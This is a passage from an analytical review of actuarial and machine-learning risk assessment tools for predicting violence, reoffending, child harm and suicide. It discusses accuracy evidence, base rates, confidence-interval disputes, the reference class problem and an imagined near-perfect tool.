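In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, the same group (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) then made the missing comparison by pooling only studies that tested tools directly against unstructured judgements. They registered their methods in advance so that they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. The 31 studies they found included 45,673 risk judgements and gave 169 separate measures of accuracy.

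Tools were significantly more accurate than practitioners at predicting violent, sexual and any offending. This held after the researchers allowed for risk of bias, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome. This is the best evidence that the tools' advantage does not come only from flaws in the older studies.

Tools probably have a moderate advantage. In most of the meta-analyses that Viljoen and colleagues examined in 2021, the pooled AUC for unstructured judgement was at least 0.56 but below 0.64, while recent pooled figures for tools are often close to 0.7. An unaided practitioner might therefore rank about 60 of every 100 pairs correctly, and a tool about 70. This gap is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different groups of people. It would matter a good deal to a parole system with thousands of cases a year, but it is too small to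 show that practitioners know nothing and tools are reliable.

### The record of structured professional judgement

The 2025 result concerns total scores, which assessors get by adding up a tool's items. Structured professional judgement leaves the final risk level to the practitioner. If discretion always added errors, practitioners' final judgements should be less accurate than the total scores.

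In most studies, tools do not predict better than practitioners. Laura Guy's 2008 analysis of 113 studies found that structured professional judgement predicted about as well as actuarial tools, particularly when researchers tested the practitioner's final rating rather than the sum of the items. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) reached a similar conclusion from 68 studies with 25,980 participants. Palo Alto University describes both analyses and concludes that psychologists should choose between the methods on grounds other than accuracy, such as whether they need a plan for managing the risk.

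However, in a 2009 meta-analysis discussed in the 2021 review, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that actuarial tools improved on unaided judgement by more than structured judgement did. They also noted a lack of studies that directly compared actuarial tools with structured judgement.

Results for patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals are similar for both types of tool. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools. Its main analysis included only independent tests with more than 100 patients. Independence matters because studies by a tool's own designers have reported accuracy about twice as high as independent studies, according to a 2013 analysis that Palo Alto University cites.

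| Tool | Type | Pooled AUC, violent reoffending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| H10 | Ten historical items of the HCR-20 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | Structured professional judgement | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| VRAG | Actuarial | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | Actuarial, designed for sexual offences | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

The ten historical items alone did at least as well as the full HCR-20, which also covers the patient's current mental state and future circumstances. The intervals overlap too much to show that the shorter list is better, but the other items do not seem to have improved the ranking. The extra items may still help staff decide how to treat a patient.

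Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, partly because of poor statistical analysis, and only one study reported calibration. The review therefore gives little reason to prefer the HCR-20 or the VRAG for its accuracy, and even the pooled figures may be too favourable.

Child protection is one field where structured judgement may do better than actuarial tools. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 studies, found an overall AUC of 0.69 and higher accuracy for tools that structure a professional's judgement than for actuarial ones. But part of the difference may come from how much information each tool collected and from whom. The structured tools included an 18-item guide and a 75-item form for specialists. One of the actuarial tools had five questions, and the researchers classed it as self-report.

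The similar results for the two methods suggest that much of the benefit comes from making the practitioner consider the right facts. After rating 20 relevant factors, a psychologist is less likely to be misled by a good first impression. But equal accuracy does not show that the practitioner's final judgement improves the forecast. A formula with the same accuracy would cost less and be easier to check.

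### Is the comparison rigged?

Recht, a computer scientist, accepts the evidence for Meehl's conclusion but thinks it is unsurprising. He argues that statistical rules outperform practitioners almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge forecasts by their average success.

His argument starts with people whose recorded facts are identical. Take ten men with the same file, of whom three will reoffend. Anyone who has only the files must treat the ten alike, since nothing in the files distinguishes them. The Brier score, a common way of marking forecasts, gives each one a penalty equal to the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Reoffending counts as 1 and not reoffending as 0. If a forecaster gives all ten men the probability p, the average penalty is:

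0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.3. A practitioner might instead give half of the men a 10 per cent risk and the other half 50 per cent. If the practitioner cannot tell which men are higher risk, the expected penalty is 0.25, even though the forecasts still average 30 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to any group. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is always the group's actual rate of reoffending. Other scoring rules may have a different best forecast, but it still depends only on that rate and the rule. Statisticians estimate these rates by counting past cases, so if the future resembles the past, their forecasts will be close to the best possible. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

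The mathematics is correct, but "rigged" overstates what it shows. It proves that some rule is unbeatable for a given set of facts, without proving that the SORAG or any other real tool is that rule. Developers may have too few cases, choose poor items or use the tool on a different population. In Grove's analysis, clinicians clearly outperformed the formulas in a small share of comparisons, which would be impossible if a formula always had to win.

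A practitioner can also beat the best rule based on the files when predictions are scored on average. Suppose the psychologist learns that one of the ten men has made a definite plan to attack his brother, and so puts that man's risk at 100 per cent and the risk of each of the other nine at two in nine. If the man does reoffend, the average penalty is about 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the rule. The practitioner loses in Recht's proof because everyone has the same information. Meehl's answer to clinicians who claimed special insight was to count how often such insights turned out to be right.

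Recht's objection is stronger against the claim that a better forecast leads to a better decision. A doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score omits. Someone also has to reduce each case to a list of facts and a yes-or-no outcome before tools and practitioners can be compared. Recht worries that institutions will reshape decisions to fit the formula, and that the people affected care more about their own case than about the average.

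These are good reasons not to let a forecast settle the whole decision, but much weaker reasons to prefer a less accurate forecast. If a less accurate method leads a parole board to release 20 more men who go on to commit assaults, the victims are 20 particular people, even though researchers first notice the extra harm in an average.

### Machine learning

Older actuarial tools add up scores for a short list of items. Machine-learning tools search past cases for patterns, including combinations of facts that no designer thought of. They ought to predict better if reoffending depends on complicated combinations.

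The most encouraging result comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from the behaviour of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They could make this comparison because courts had assigned cases to judges at random. In their simulations, following the algorithm's recommendations could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent. "Crime" meant mainly failure to appear in court, so the 24.7 per cent figure does not measure a reduction in violence.

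Using the same data, Ashesh Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in prediction. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where they made such mistakes gave better results. Whether replacing every human decision also gave better results depended on how one weighed the different outcomes.

In another study, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendations of a simpler tool, the nine-factor American Public Safety Assessment, were worse than the decisions of judges acting alone. The tool made more errors in predicting who would reoffend and produced more false positives. Following its recommendations would have led to cash bail too often. A court therefore needs evidence about the particular tool it plans to use and cannot rely on the general record of formulas.

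Machine learning has not shown a clear advantage over older formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence as mixed. They suggest that complex methods help most with rich material such as images, sound or text, whereas a criminal justice file often contains little more than age, offences and employment. They found only one advanced machine learning system in use, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

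Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) write in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* that the accuracy of machine learning "vastly exceeds" that of traditional assessments, but their table of 11 earlier studies does not show this. The AUCs in the table range from 0.69 to 0.82, which overlaps with the 0.64 to 0.73 that an earlier review found for six ordinary pretrial tools. Regression and closely related methods, which predate the current interest in machine learning, performed best in five of the seven studies that included them, and neural networks performed best in one of six. The AUCs are compatible with a small improvement, but the difference between them would not measure it because the studies covered different populations and outcomes.

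Some models for predicting violence have much higher AUCs, but these are hard to believe. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 models with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. Only three of the 38 studies tested a model on people from another place or period, and one of these reported that its model did not generalise well. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent cases for every factor they used, although the standard for such methods is more than 20. With so few cases, a model can fit patterns that exist only by chance in the sample, which is called overfitting. In six studies, one of the predictors may have been part of the definition of violence, which would make the forecast partly circular. Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and concluded that the models' clinical usefulness was poor.

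Machine learning can still be useful where records are detailed and the task is narrow. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, a 2025 case study, describes a model for choosing 100 people a month for help from a mental health team. Random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, consistently beat the other kinds of model. Of the 100 people with the highest predicted risk in the final test year, 82 returned to jail in the following year. This result does not show that the same method would work for violence, because serious violent offences are much less common than jail bookings and so harder to predict.

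### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can use case notes and other text that older tools cannot. Most published tests of how well they predict reoffending have not included such text.

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on 1,000 defendants from Florida. Each model received a short description of the person's age, sex, current charge and number of earlier offences, plus race in some runs, and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. None of the models did better than COMPAS or the combined vote of untrained people. Their average accuracy was less than two percentage points below that of COMPAS, although nobody had trained them for the task. They also predicted reoffending too often. They became more accurate when the researchers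 also gave them the COMPAS score or the human predictions.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But Recht's argument about identical files applies to any model. If two defendants have the same age, charge and record, no model can predict from those facts which one will reoffend. A better model can help only if the old formula used the facts badly or the new model has more information.

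*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a language model to compare pairs of defendants. The model's predictions explained nothing about reoffending beyond what the recorded facts already explained. But those facts predicted very little in that sample, so the model had little useful information.

*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, a 2025 study of low-security correctional facilities, used a language model to measure features of messages between residents. These measures helped predict who would reoffend. The facilities had few other useful facts about the residents, so the study shows that text can help when records are sparse, but not that a language model would predict reoffending better than a well-designed scale such as the VRAG-R.

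In child protection, researchers have used language models more to read records than to forecast harm. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could identify types of drug in child welfare records. This could help with scoring the facts of a case, but it doesn't show how well a model would combine those facts into a prediction.

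Ordinary accuracy figures can also hide a problem with forecasts of harm to children. A child protection service needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if it does nothing. But its records include children who were safe because caseworkers helped them, and a model trained on their outcomes will class similar children as low risk. Staff who follow the model may then stop helping the kind of family for whom help worked. One solution is to train the model only on cases in which the service did not intervene, provided the records contain every fact that influenced both the decision whether to intervene and the outcome.

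*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic would notice this problem when asked to write a prediction program. Without a hint, none of the six earlier models handled it correctly in the child welfare task, and the five newer ones did so in 23 per cent of their answers. In another 57 per cent, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not solve it in the program. Almost all of the newer models' programs were correct once the prompt described how the service's decisions affect the outcomes.

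## What a group statistic says about one person

Paul's SORAG score puts him in a band where 39 per cent of the men reoffended violently within seven years. A parole board has to decide about Paul alone, and he will either commit another violent offence or not. Critics of actuarial tools often object that you cannot infer anything about an individual from a group statistic.

This objection mixes several problems. The event may be so rare that most people labelled high-risk never do what was predicted. The group may be too small for its rate to be reliable. Paul may belong to other groups with other rates. And what he does after his release may depend partly on chance events that no file could contain. Better data would help with only some of these problems.

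### Rare events and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of future reoffenders whom a tool classes as high risk. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it classes as low risk. Together with the base rate, they determine the positive predictive value:

(sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line gives correct alarms as a share of everyone assessed, and the bottom line gives all alarms. Suppose staff assess 1,000 people with a tool that is 90 per cent sensitive and 90 per cent specific, much better than the real tools described so far.

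| Base rate | People who will reoffend | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Half of the alarms are false at a base rate of 10 per cent, and about 92 per cent are false at 1 per cent. At the lower base rate, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.1 per cent for half of its alarms to be correct.

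The alarm still raises a person's estimated risk from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. That might be a good reason to offer extra help, but it would be a much weaker reason to keep somebody in prison.

Real tools make more mistakes than this one. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples, totalling almost 25,000 people from 13 countries, and covered nine common tools, including the SORAG, the VRAG and the HCR-20. The tools for predicting violence had a sensitivity of 92 per cent but a specificity of only 36 per cent, so they gave false alarms for almost two thirds of the people who did not become violent.

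In the median sample, 41 per cent of the people flagged by tools that predict violence were later violent. The figure was 23 per cent for tools that predict sexual offending and 52 per cent for tools that predict any offence. Fazel and colleagues counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. When they counted only people rated high risk, the violence tools wrongly flagged far fewer people but missed more of those who became violent.

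The tools seemed better at identifying people who were safe to release, since 91 per cent of those with a low-risk result were not violent. But the median base rate of violence was 32 per cent, so a board that called everybody safe would have been right about 68 per cent of them, and the tools' contribution was the improvement from 68 to 91 per cent. Fazel and colleagues suggested using the tools to screen out low-risk people and concluded that the evidence did not support using them as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release.

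The same tools would give more false alarms in a less violent population. At the review's sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be about 40 per cent when the base rate is 32 per cent, 14 per cent when it is 10 per cent, and 7 per cent when it is 5 per cent. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across populations, which they may not.

*A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* gives an extreme example, from a test of a five-item screening tool on 13,806 patients who had left hospital. Within a year, six of the 2,359 patients who scored below the cut-off had a conviction for a violent offence, but so did only about 1 per cent of those above it. The odds of a conviction were nearly four times as high above the cut-off, so the tool did separate the patients to some extent. Even so, a doctor who treated everyone above it as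 dangerous would have been wrong in about 99 cases out of 100.

### The margin-of-error dispute

The calculations so far have treated each rate as exact, but researchers estimate it from a sample, and a small sample can be misleading. Statisticians show this uncertainty with a confidence interval. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate for about 95 of every 100 samples.

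Suppose that 25 of the 50 men in a risk category reoffended. Another 50 men from the same population might have given a rate of 44 or 58 per cent instead. A formula that Wilson published in 1927 turns the observed rate, p, and the number of people, n, into an interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 per cent interval, z is 1.96. When p is one half, the formula simplifies to:

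0.5 ± 1.96 / (2√(n + 3.84))

The interval runs from about 37 to 63 per cent with 50 men, and would run from about 49 to 51 per cent with 5,000.

In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke used Wilson's formula to argue that actuarial tools provide almost no information about individuals. They calculated an interval for each risk category of the VRAG and the Static-99, using the number of people in the category. To find the margin of error for one person, they then kept the same rate but set n to 1. In the example, this widens the interval to about 5 to 95 per cent.

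The intervals for the real tools were just as wide. In the fifth of the VRAG's nine categories, 41 of 116 men (35 per cent) reoffended. The interval for the group was 27 to 44 per cent, and the supposed interval for an individual was 3 to 91 per cent. Hart, Michie and Cooke concluded that errors of this size made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

In *More prejudicial than probative?*, Cooke (2010) presented the argument to Scottish lawyers. He described a 19-year-old student whom a social worker had rated as high risk using the Risk Matrix 2000, an actuarial tool for men with sexual offences. The rating implied a 26 per cent chance of another sexual offence within five years. Cooke gave an interval of 19 to 34 per cent for the group and 2 to 88 per cent for the student. A sheriff who accepted the student's interval would have had little reason to consider the score.

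Several statisticians replied that the individual intervals were a mistake. Imrey and Dawid (2014) give the most detailed reply in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, pointing out that n is the number of people whose outcomes have been observed. A sample of one person can only have a reoffending rate of 0 or 100 per cent, so it is a mistake to set n to 1 while keeping a rate of 50 per cent.

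A real sample of one man can only have a reoffending rate of 0 or 100 per cent. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 0 to 79 per cent if he does not reoffend and 21 to 100 per cent if he does. If the true rate is 20 per cent, the second interval excludes it, and that interval occurs one time in five. The formula therefore does not produce a 95 per cent interval for a sample this small.

Imrey and Dawid's more basic objection is that changing the sample size, n, cannot change what the estimate is about. A smaller sample gives a less precise estimate of the same group rate, but does not show how members of the group differ from each other.

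Hart, Michie and Cooke describe a game in which a player draws one card from an ordinary pack and wins unless it is a diamond. They gave the player a 75 per cent chance of winning, with an interval of 12 to 99 per cent for a single draw. But the chance is exactly 75 per cent, because 39 of the 52 cards win. Only the result of the draw is uncertain. Mossman (2015) explains in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* that a ticket paying one dollar for a win is worth 75 cents, even if the player will draw only once.

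Cooke also compared risk assessment with guessing a man's weight from his height. The best guess for a Scottish man who is 1.7 metres tall is 78 kilograms, but 95 per cent of such men weigh between 61 and 95 kilograms. This interval is legitimate because weight varies along a scale, so a man's weight can fall within it. Reoffending is a yes-or-no outcome, and neither "yes" nor "no" can fall within a range such as 2 to 88 per cent. Imrey and Dawid found that Cooke and Michie made this kind of error in a later paper by applying a formula for measurements to yes-or-no outcomes.

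Hart and Cooke later said that the margins of error for individuals were "either large, unknown, or incalculable". "Incalculable" is partly right, because if every man has his own risk, different from his group's, nobody can calculate it from data on other men. But a psychologist who interviews him cannot calculate it either. As Imrey and Dawid argue, anyone who insisted on a narrow interval for each person's own risk would have to abandon every method of risk assessment.

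A board can also make a sensible decision without such an interval. Mossman imagines two sisters who bet on pennies drawn from jars. Each ticket pays a dollar if the next penny comes from the Denver mint. They have drawn 111 pennies from one jar, replacing each one, and 19 were from Denver. Neither sister knows which penny will come out next, and the jar's true share of Denver pennies could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 25 per cent. Still, a sister who knows only these draws should value the ticket at about 17 cents, and she would lose money over time if she ignored the draws. Mossman took the numbers from the VRAG's fourth category, where 19 of 111 men reoffended.

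The penny example differs from risk assessment because pennies have no interests and a lost bet sends nobody to prison. Mossman says he agrees with readers who object to confining people on the principles of rational betting. Their moral objection is to how the estimate is used, and it would apply equally to a very precise estimate.

The width of the group interval does matter. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, consider a policy of confining people whose category has a reoffending rate above some threshold. If the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, knowing the true rate would probably not change the decision. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the decision may be wrong, but following the best estimate is still reasonable.

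Hart, Michie and Cooke were therefore right to complain about small categories. The VRAG's top category contained nine men, all of whom reoffended, and its interval was 70 to 100 per cent. Hart, Michie and Cooke thought the nine categories supported only three distinct levels of risk because many of the intervals overlapped. Imrey and Dawid found five levels by using the steady rise in reoffending from one category to the next, which lets the data from all the men contribute to each estimate. More cases would narrow the intervals further. A court should ask how many people a percentage is based on, but ignore any interval calculated by setting that number to one.

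### One man, several comparison groups

A rate can be very precise and still come from a group unlike the person being assessed, and a larger sample of the same group would not fix this. Cooke describes the case of Lord Watson, who was 56 and had a conviction for fire-raising. His assessor used the LSI-R, a tool for predicting general reoffending. Its developers had based it on Canadian prisoners with an average age of about 27, and had not considered fire-raising. Lord Watson was not Canadian and had not been in prison before. The appeal court accepted that Cooke's report cast doubt on the assessment.

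The 19-year-old student's case is less clear. He had never lived with a partner for two years, which counted against him on the Risk Matrix 2000, as did his age. Cooke points out that few students of 19 have lived with a partner for that long. Not having done so may suggest difficulty with relationships in a man of 40, but it suggests almost nothing about a teenager. The student belonged both to the group of young men without a long relationship and to the narrower group of students too young to have had one.

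Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Everybody belongs to many groups, and the groups have different rates. Suppose researchers followed 200 men with scores like Paul's, and 78 of them, or 39 per cent, reoffended. Relatives had offered 100 of the men a home after release. Of those 100, 28 reoffended, compared with 50 of the other 100. If Paul's sister has offered him a room, he belongs both to a group with a rate of 39 per cent and to a group with a rate of 28 per cent, and both figures are correct.

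The board seems to have good reason to use the narrower group, because its members are more like Paul. The researchers could divide it again by age, drinking, work and type of victim, but each division would leave fewer men and make the estimate less reliable. Ten yes-or-no facts would create 1,024 possible combinations, far more than the number of men in the study. If only ten men matched Paul on all the facts that seemed important, and four of them reoffended, the interval for their rate would be about 17 to 69 per cent.

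An actuarial tool gets around this problem by adding points for each fact. The SORAG adds the same number of points for alcohol problems whether a man is 25 or 50, so data from men of all ages can help to set that number. The tool can then estimate a man's risk even if nobody in the sample had his exact combination of facts. This method assumes that each fact affects risk in roughly the same way for everybody, and the student's missing relationship is an example of how that assumption can fail.

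Choosing a tool also means choosing a comparison group. Two tools can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people. Suppose tool A relies mainly on criminal history, tool B relies mainly on drinking and relationships, and researchers try both on the same 200 men.

| Result | Men | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| High risk on both tools | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| High risk on tool A only | 50 | 20 (40%) |
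| High risk on tool B only | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Low risk on both tools | 50 | 10 (20%) |

For both tools, 50 per cent of the men in the high-risk category reoffended, as did 30 per cent of those in the low-risk category. Yet the tools put 100 of the 200 men in different categories. Tool A gives a man in the second row a risk of 50 per cent and tool B gives him a risk of 30 per cent, and each figure is correct for the group it describes.

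Anyone with both results could give him a figure of 40 per cent. But his prison probably uses only one tool, so his label depends on which one it bought. Imrey and Dawid accept that real tools may disagree in this way, and that there may be no objective reason to prefer one. A high accuracy figure is therefore a poor answer to a prisoner who asks why he got this particular label.

The place and period also define a comparison group. In *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, Singh, Fazel and colleagues collected data on 13,045 people from 57 samples because studies of risk assessment tools often failed to report how many high-risk people became violent. Mossman cites their work as evidence that the rate of violence among people with the same assessment result differs from place to place. The SORAG's results in Austria fit this pattern. A local study can correct the percentages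 if the local population supplies enough cases.

### Does one person have a true probability?

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) asks whether it makes sense to think that Paul has a true risk of his own and that the groups are only ways of estimating it. He separates theories that treat probability as a property of groups from theories that apply it to single events.

On a group theory, a 39 per cent risk means that 39 of every 100 similar men reoffend. This is easy to check, but it can't be applied to Paul until somebody has decided which men are similar to him. A theory about single events avoids this difficulty. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Obama said that the evidence about his whereabouts had made it "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden either was in the house or was not, and there was no long series of similar houses to count. The figure was how confident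 someone should have been, given the information available. Mossman also understands risk estimates as degrees of belief that can guide a decision.

Alternatively, each man may have a hidden tendency to reoffend, like a bent coin's tendency to land on heads. Imrey and Dawid show why ordinary follow-up studies cannot measure it. Suppose every man in one population has a 60 per cent risk of reoffending, while in another, 60 per cent of the men are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. Both populations would have a reoffending rate of 60 per cent, so their follow-up results would look the same.

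If we choose two men at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), the chance that neither does is 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), and the chance that exactly one does is 48 per cent. The two populations would also give matching figures for samples of any other size. A researcher who sees one outcome for each man cannot tell whether the men all have the same risk or completely different ones.

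Repeated observations could separate the two cases. If researchers could watch each man through the same period five times, the men in the second population would do the same thing every time, while those in the first would vary. Doctors can do something like this with migraines or epileptic seizures, which recur often enough for a patient's history to show that patient's risk. Imrey and Dawid mention a study in which researchers interviewed 132 people with mental illness every week about events that included violence. But nobody can release a prisoner five times from the same starting point to see how often he commits a serious assault.

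Dawid also tries starting with individual probabilities and asking what they imply about the frequencies in groups. This gives each person essentially one correct value, but that value depends on the information used and is usually impossible to calculate. He concludes that individual risk is still a deeply problematic idea in philosophy, but that people can use it in practice if they are careful.

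One of his examples shows that an estimate of someone's risk depends on the information available. Researchers scanned the brains of released offenders during a task that required them to hold back a response. Of those with low activity in one region, 52 per cent were rearrested within four years, compared with 31 per cent of those with high activity. Before the scan, the best estimate of a man's risk would be somewhere between the two figures. Afterwards it would be one or the other, even though the scan had not changed him.

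The question "What is Paul's true risk?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what information the answer is based on. If a board knows only his SORAG score, and he comes from a population like the one the tool's developers studied, 39 per cent is a good answer. Once the board learns about his sister's offer, another figure may be better. Neither figure measures something inside Paul, and a report to a court should say which group and which facts its figure depends on.

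Mossman and Sellke go further, arguing that unspecified differences between members of a group should not affect a rational decision. They are right about differences that nobody can identify, since a board cannot act on them. Their argument is less convincing for facts the board could discover with a telephone call. If calling Paul's sister might change the estimate considerably, the board has a reason to call her before deciding.

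### Chance that more data would not remove

A board that made every useful call might still be unable to predict what Paul will do. Imrey and Dawid describe violence as the result of a provocation that is too strong for a person's resistance at that moment. How many provocations a person meets is partly luck, and a man who reoffended might not have done so if he had taken a different bus. Resistance rises and falls with health, drink and mood. A weapon in the room may determine whether an argument becomes a serious assault.

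If this is right, knowing a man's risk exactly would not be enough to predict his behaviour. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. According to Imrey and Dawid, prediction can be highly accurate only if chance plays little part, so that most people's risks are close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the tool can distinguish the high-risk people from the low-risk ones. Better data can help only with the second condition. A nearly perfect tool such as the SARAT would be possible only if people's future behaviour were already largely settled when they were assessed.

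A simple calculation shows how far chance can limit a tool. Suppose that 500 prisoners each have a 20 per cent risk and another 500 each have a 60 per cent risk, and that a tool identifies every man's risk correctly.

| True risk | Men | Reoffend | Do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 60% | 500 | 300 | 200 |

The AUC compares pairs of men, one who reoffends and one who does not. The man who reoffends has the higher risk in 50 per cent of these pairs, and the two men have the same risk in about 42 per cent. Ties count as half, so the AUC is about 0.71. This tool measures each man's risk perfectly, but its AUC is no better than the VRAG-R's.

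The VRAG-R may not have reached the limit, because an AUC of 0.71 could also come from a mediocre tool in a population where better information would reveal much larger differences. Researchers cannot tell from the AUC alone how much of the error comes from chance and how much from ignorance. They can find out only by adding information and seeing whether the predictions improve. Any improvement would mean that some of the earlier error was ignorance, but without one, the remaining error may be chance or the researchers may have collected the wrong facts.

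Past results give little reason to expect a dramatic improvement in predicting violence. Fazel and colleagues concluded in 2012 that, after 30 years of development, there was no good evidence that anyone could predict offending in most cases. Machine learning has not clearly changed this. But the AUCs in their review, 0.66 to 0.74, were similar to those of some widely used scores for heart disease. Doctors find such scores useful, although they cannot predict from them which patient will have a heart attack. A false alarm about violence, however, may lead to years in prison, whereas one about heart disease usually leads to advice or tablets.

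### Suicide risk scales

Predicting suicide involves several of these problems. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines in England, published its current guideline on self-harm in 2022. It tells clinicians not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment or leave hospital. It also tells them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes.

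The rarity of suicide explains much of this. The 2025 meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* calculated positive predictive values for populations with different base rates. It used the positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged. Multiplying the odds of the outcome by this ratio gives the odds after an alarm. The imaginary tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity has a ratio of 9, and the algorithms in the meta-analysis had ratios of about 6 to 10.

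| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.06–0.10% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 11–17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 53–66% |

Even among patients recently in hospital for self-harm, at least 83 of every 100 suicide alarms would be false. With a ratio of 50, much higher than the algorithms achieved, only about half the alarms would be correct.

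A tool can miss people at risk as well as raise false alarms. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 such patients, 20 of whom will die by suicide within a year, and a tool with a likelihood ratio of 8 identifies half of those 20. It flags about 71 patients, of whom 10 will die. The other 10 deaths will be among the 929 patients rated low risk. If staff offer further care only to flagged patients, they will withhold it from half of the people who most need it.

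Rarity is a weaker argument against predicting repeated self-harm, because more than half of the alarms would be correct. But that figure comes from machine-learning models, and a short questionnaire may not do as well. Even an accurate risk score would not show what patients need or how to support their safety, which is what NICE asks clinicians to concentrate on. Patients who have just harmed themselves may need treatment for depression, a safer place to live or help with debt, whether or not they are likely to do it again.

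## A near-perfect tool and what it would leave to the practitioner

A sufficiently accurate tool would avoid most of the false alarms that count against suicide scales and tools such as the SORAG. Wallace invented the SARAT to find out what practitioners would still have to do if a tool made very few mistakes.

Wallace began with a real system, IBM's Watson, which had beaten two former champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In 2013, IBM and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center announced that they were working together to use Watson in cancer treatment. In a demonstration video, it compared a patient's record with medical journals and guidelines and gave the doctor several treatment plans, each with a confidence level. Wallace did not think anyone could confidently call Watson nearly perfect, and he also wanted to discuss child protection, so he made up a tool instead.

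### How the SARAT would work

Ebony's caseworkers had no tool like the SARAT, which is as accurate as a prediction can be. It estimates risk and recommends an action, and practitioners could use it in health, criminal justice or child protection. It works quickly, fits into their usual routine and requires extra information only when necessary. Their organisation supports it, they know how to use it, and they have the resources to act on its results.

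Wallace also gives the SARAT four features that existing tools often lack:

- It keeps a written account of the client's life as well as the facts the formula needs, and uses both to suggest further questions and services.
- It warns the practitioner when a client is out of scope, for example when a practitioner tries to assess a woman with a formula that researchers have tested only on men.
- It prompts the practitioner to review each assessment after a set period, which may be shorter if the result depended on something changeable, such as a job.
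- It requires the practitioner to make the decision and formally accept responsibility for it.

The last feature is meant to prevent moral buffering, the weakening of a practitioner's sense of responsibility when a tool stands between them and the person affected. The SARAT's result is only advice, and nothing happens until a practitioner decides to act on it. Practitioners discuss a random selection of assessments with a third party and later find out what happened to their clients.

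Wallace admits that these safeguards do not show why anyone needs the practitioner. If the tool is that good, the practitioner's required decision could be little more than a signature, with "symbolic value rather than practical or ethical value".

His description also leaves unclear what "nearly perfect" means. The SARAT might be right about almost everybody, or it might measure each person's risk exactly but still be wrong about many people because chance events affect what they do.

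### The practical argument

People often defend professional judgement by pointing out the faults of existing tools, but this defence gets weaker whenever the tools improve. Wallace uses an imaginary tool because he wants a defence that would survive any improvement. If practitioners need to use judgement even with the SARAT, then their judgement "does more than compensate for poor technologies". His practical argument goes roughly like this:

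1. Even the best possible tool will make some errors, meet circumstances that its rules do not cover, and miss important facts about the client's current state.
2. These failures can harm people, so somebody has to deal with them.
3. The tool cannot deal with them itself.
4. Practitioners can.
5. Practitioners' judgement is therefore necessary even with the best possible tool.

He also argues that calculating a result is not the same as making a moral judgement, and this argument does not depend on any of these failures.

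The practical argument's weak point is its fourth premise. The practitioner may be unable to recognise the cases in which a tool fails, or to do any better in them.

### Finding the remaining errors

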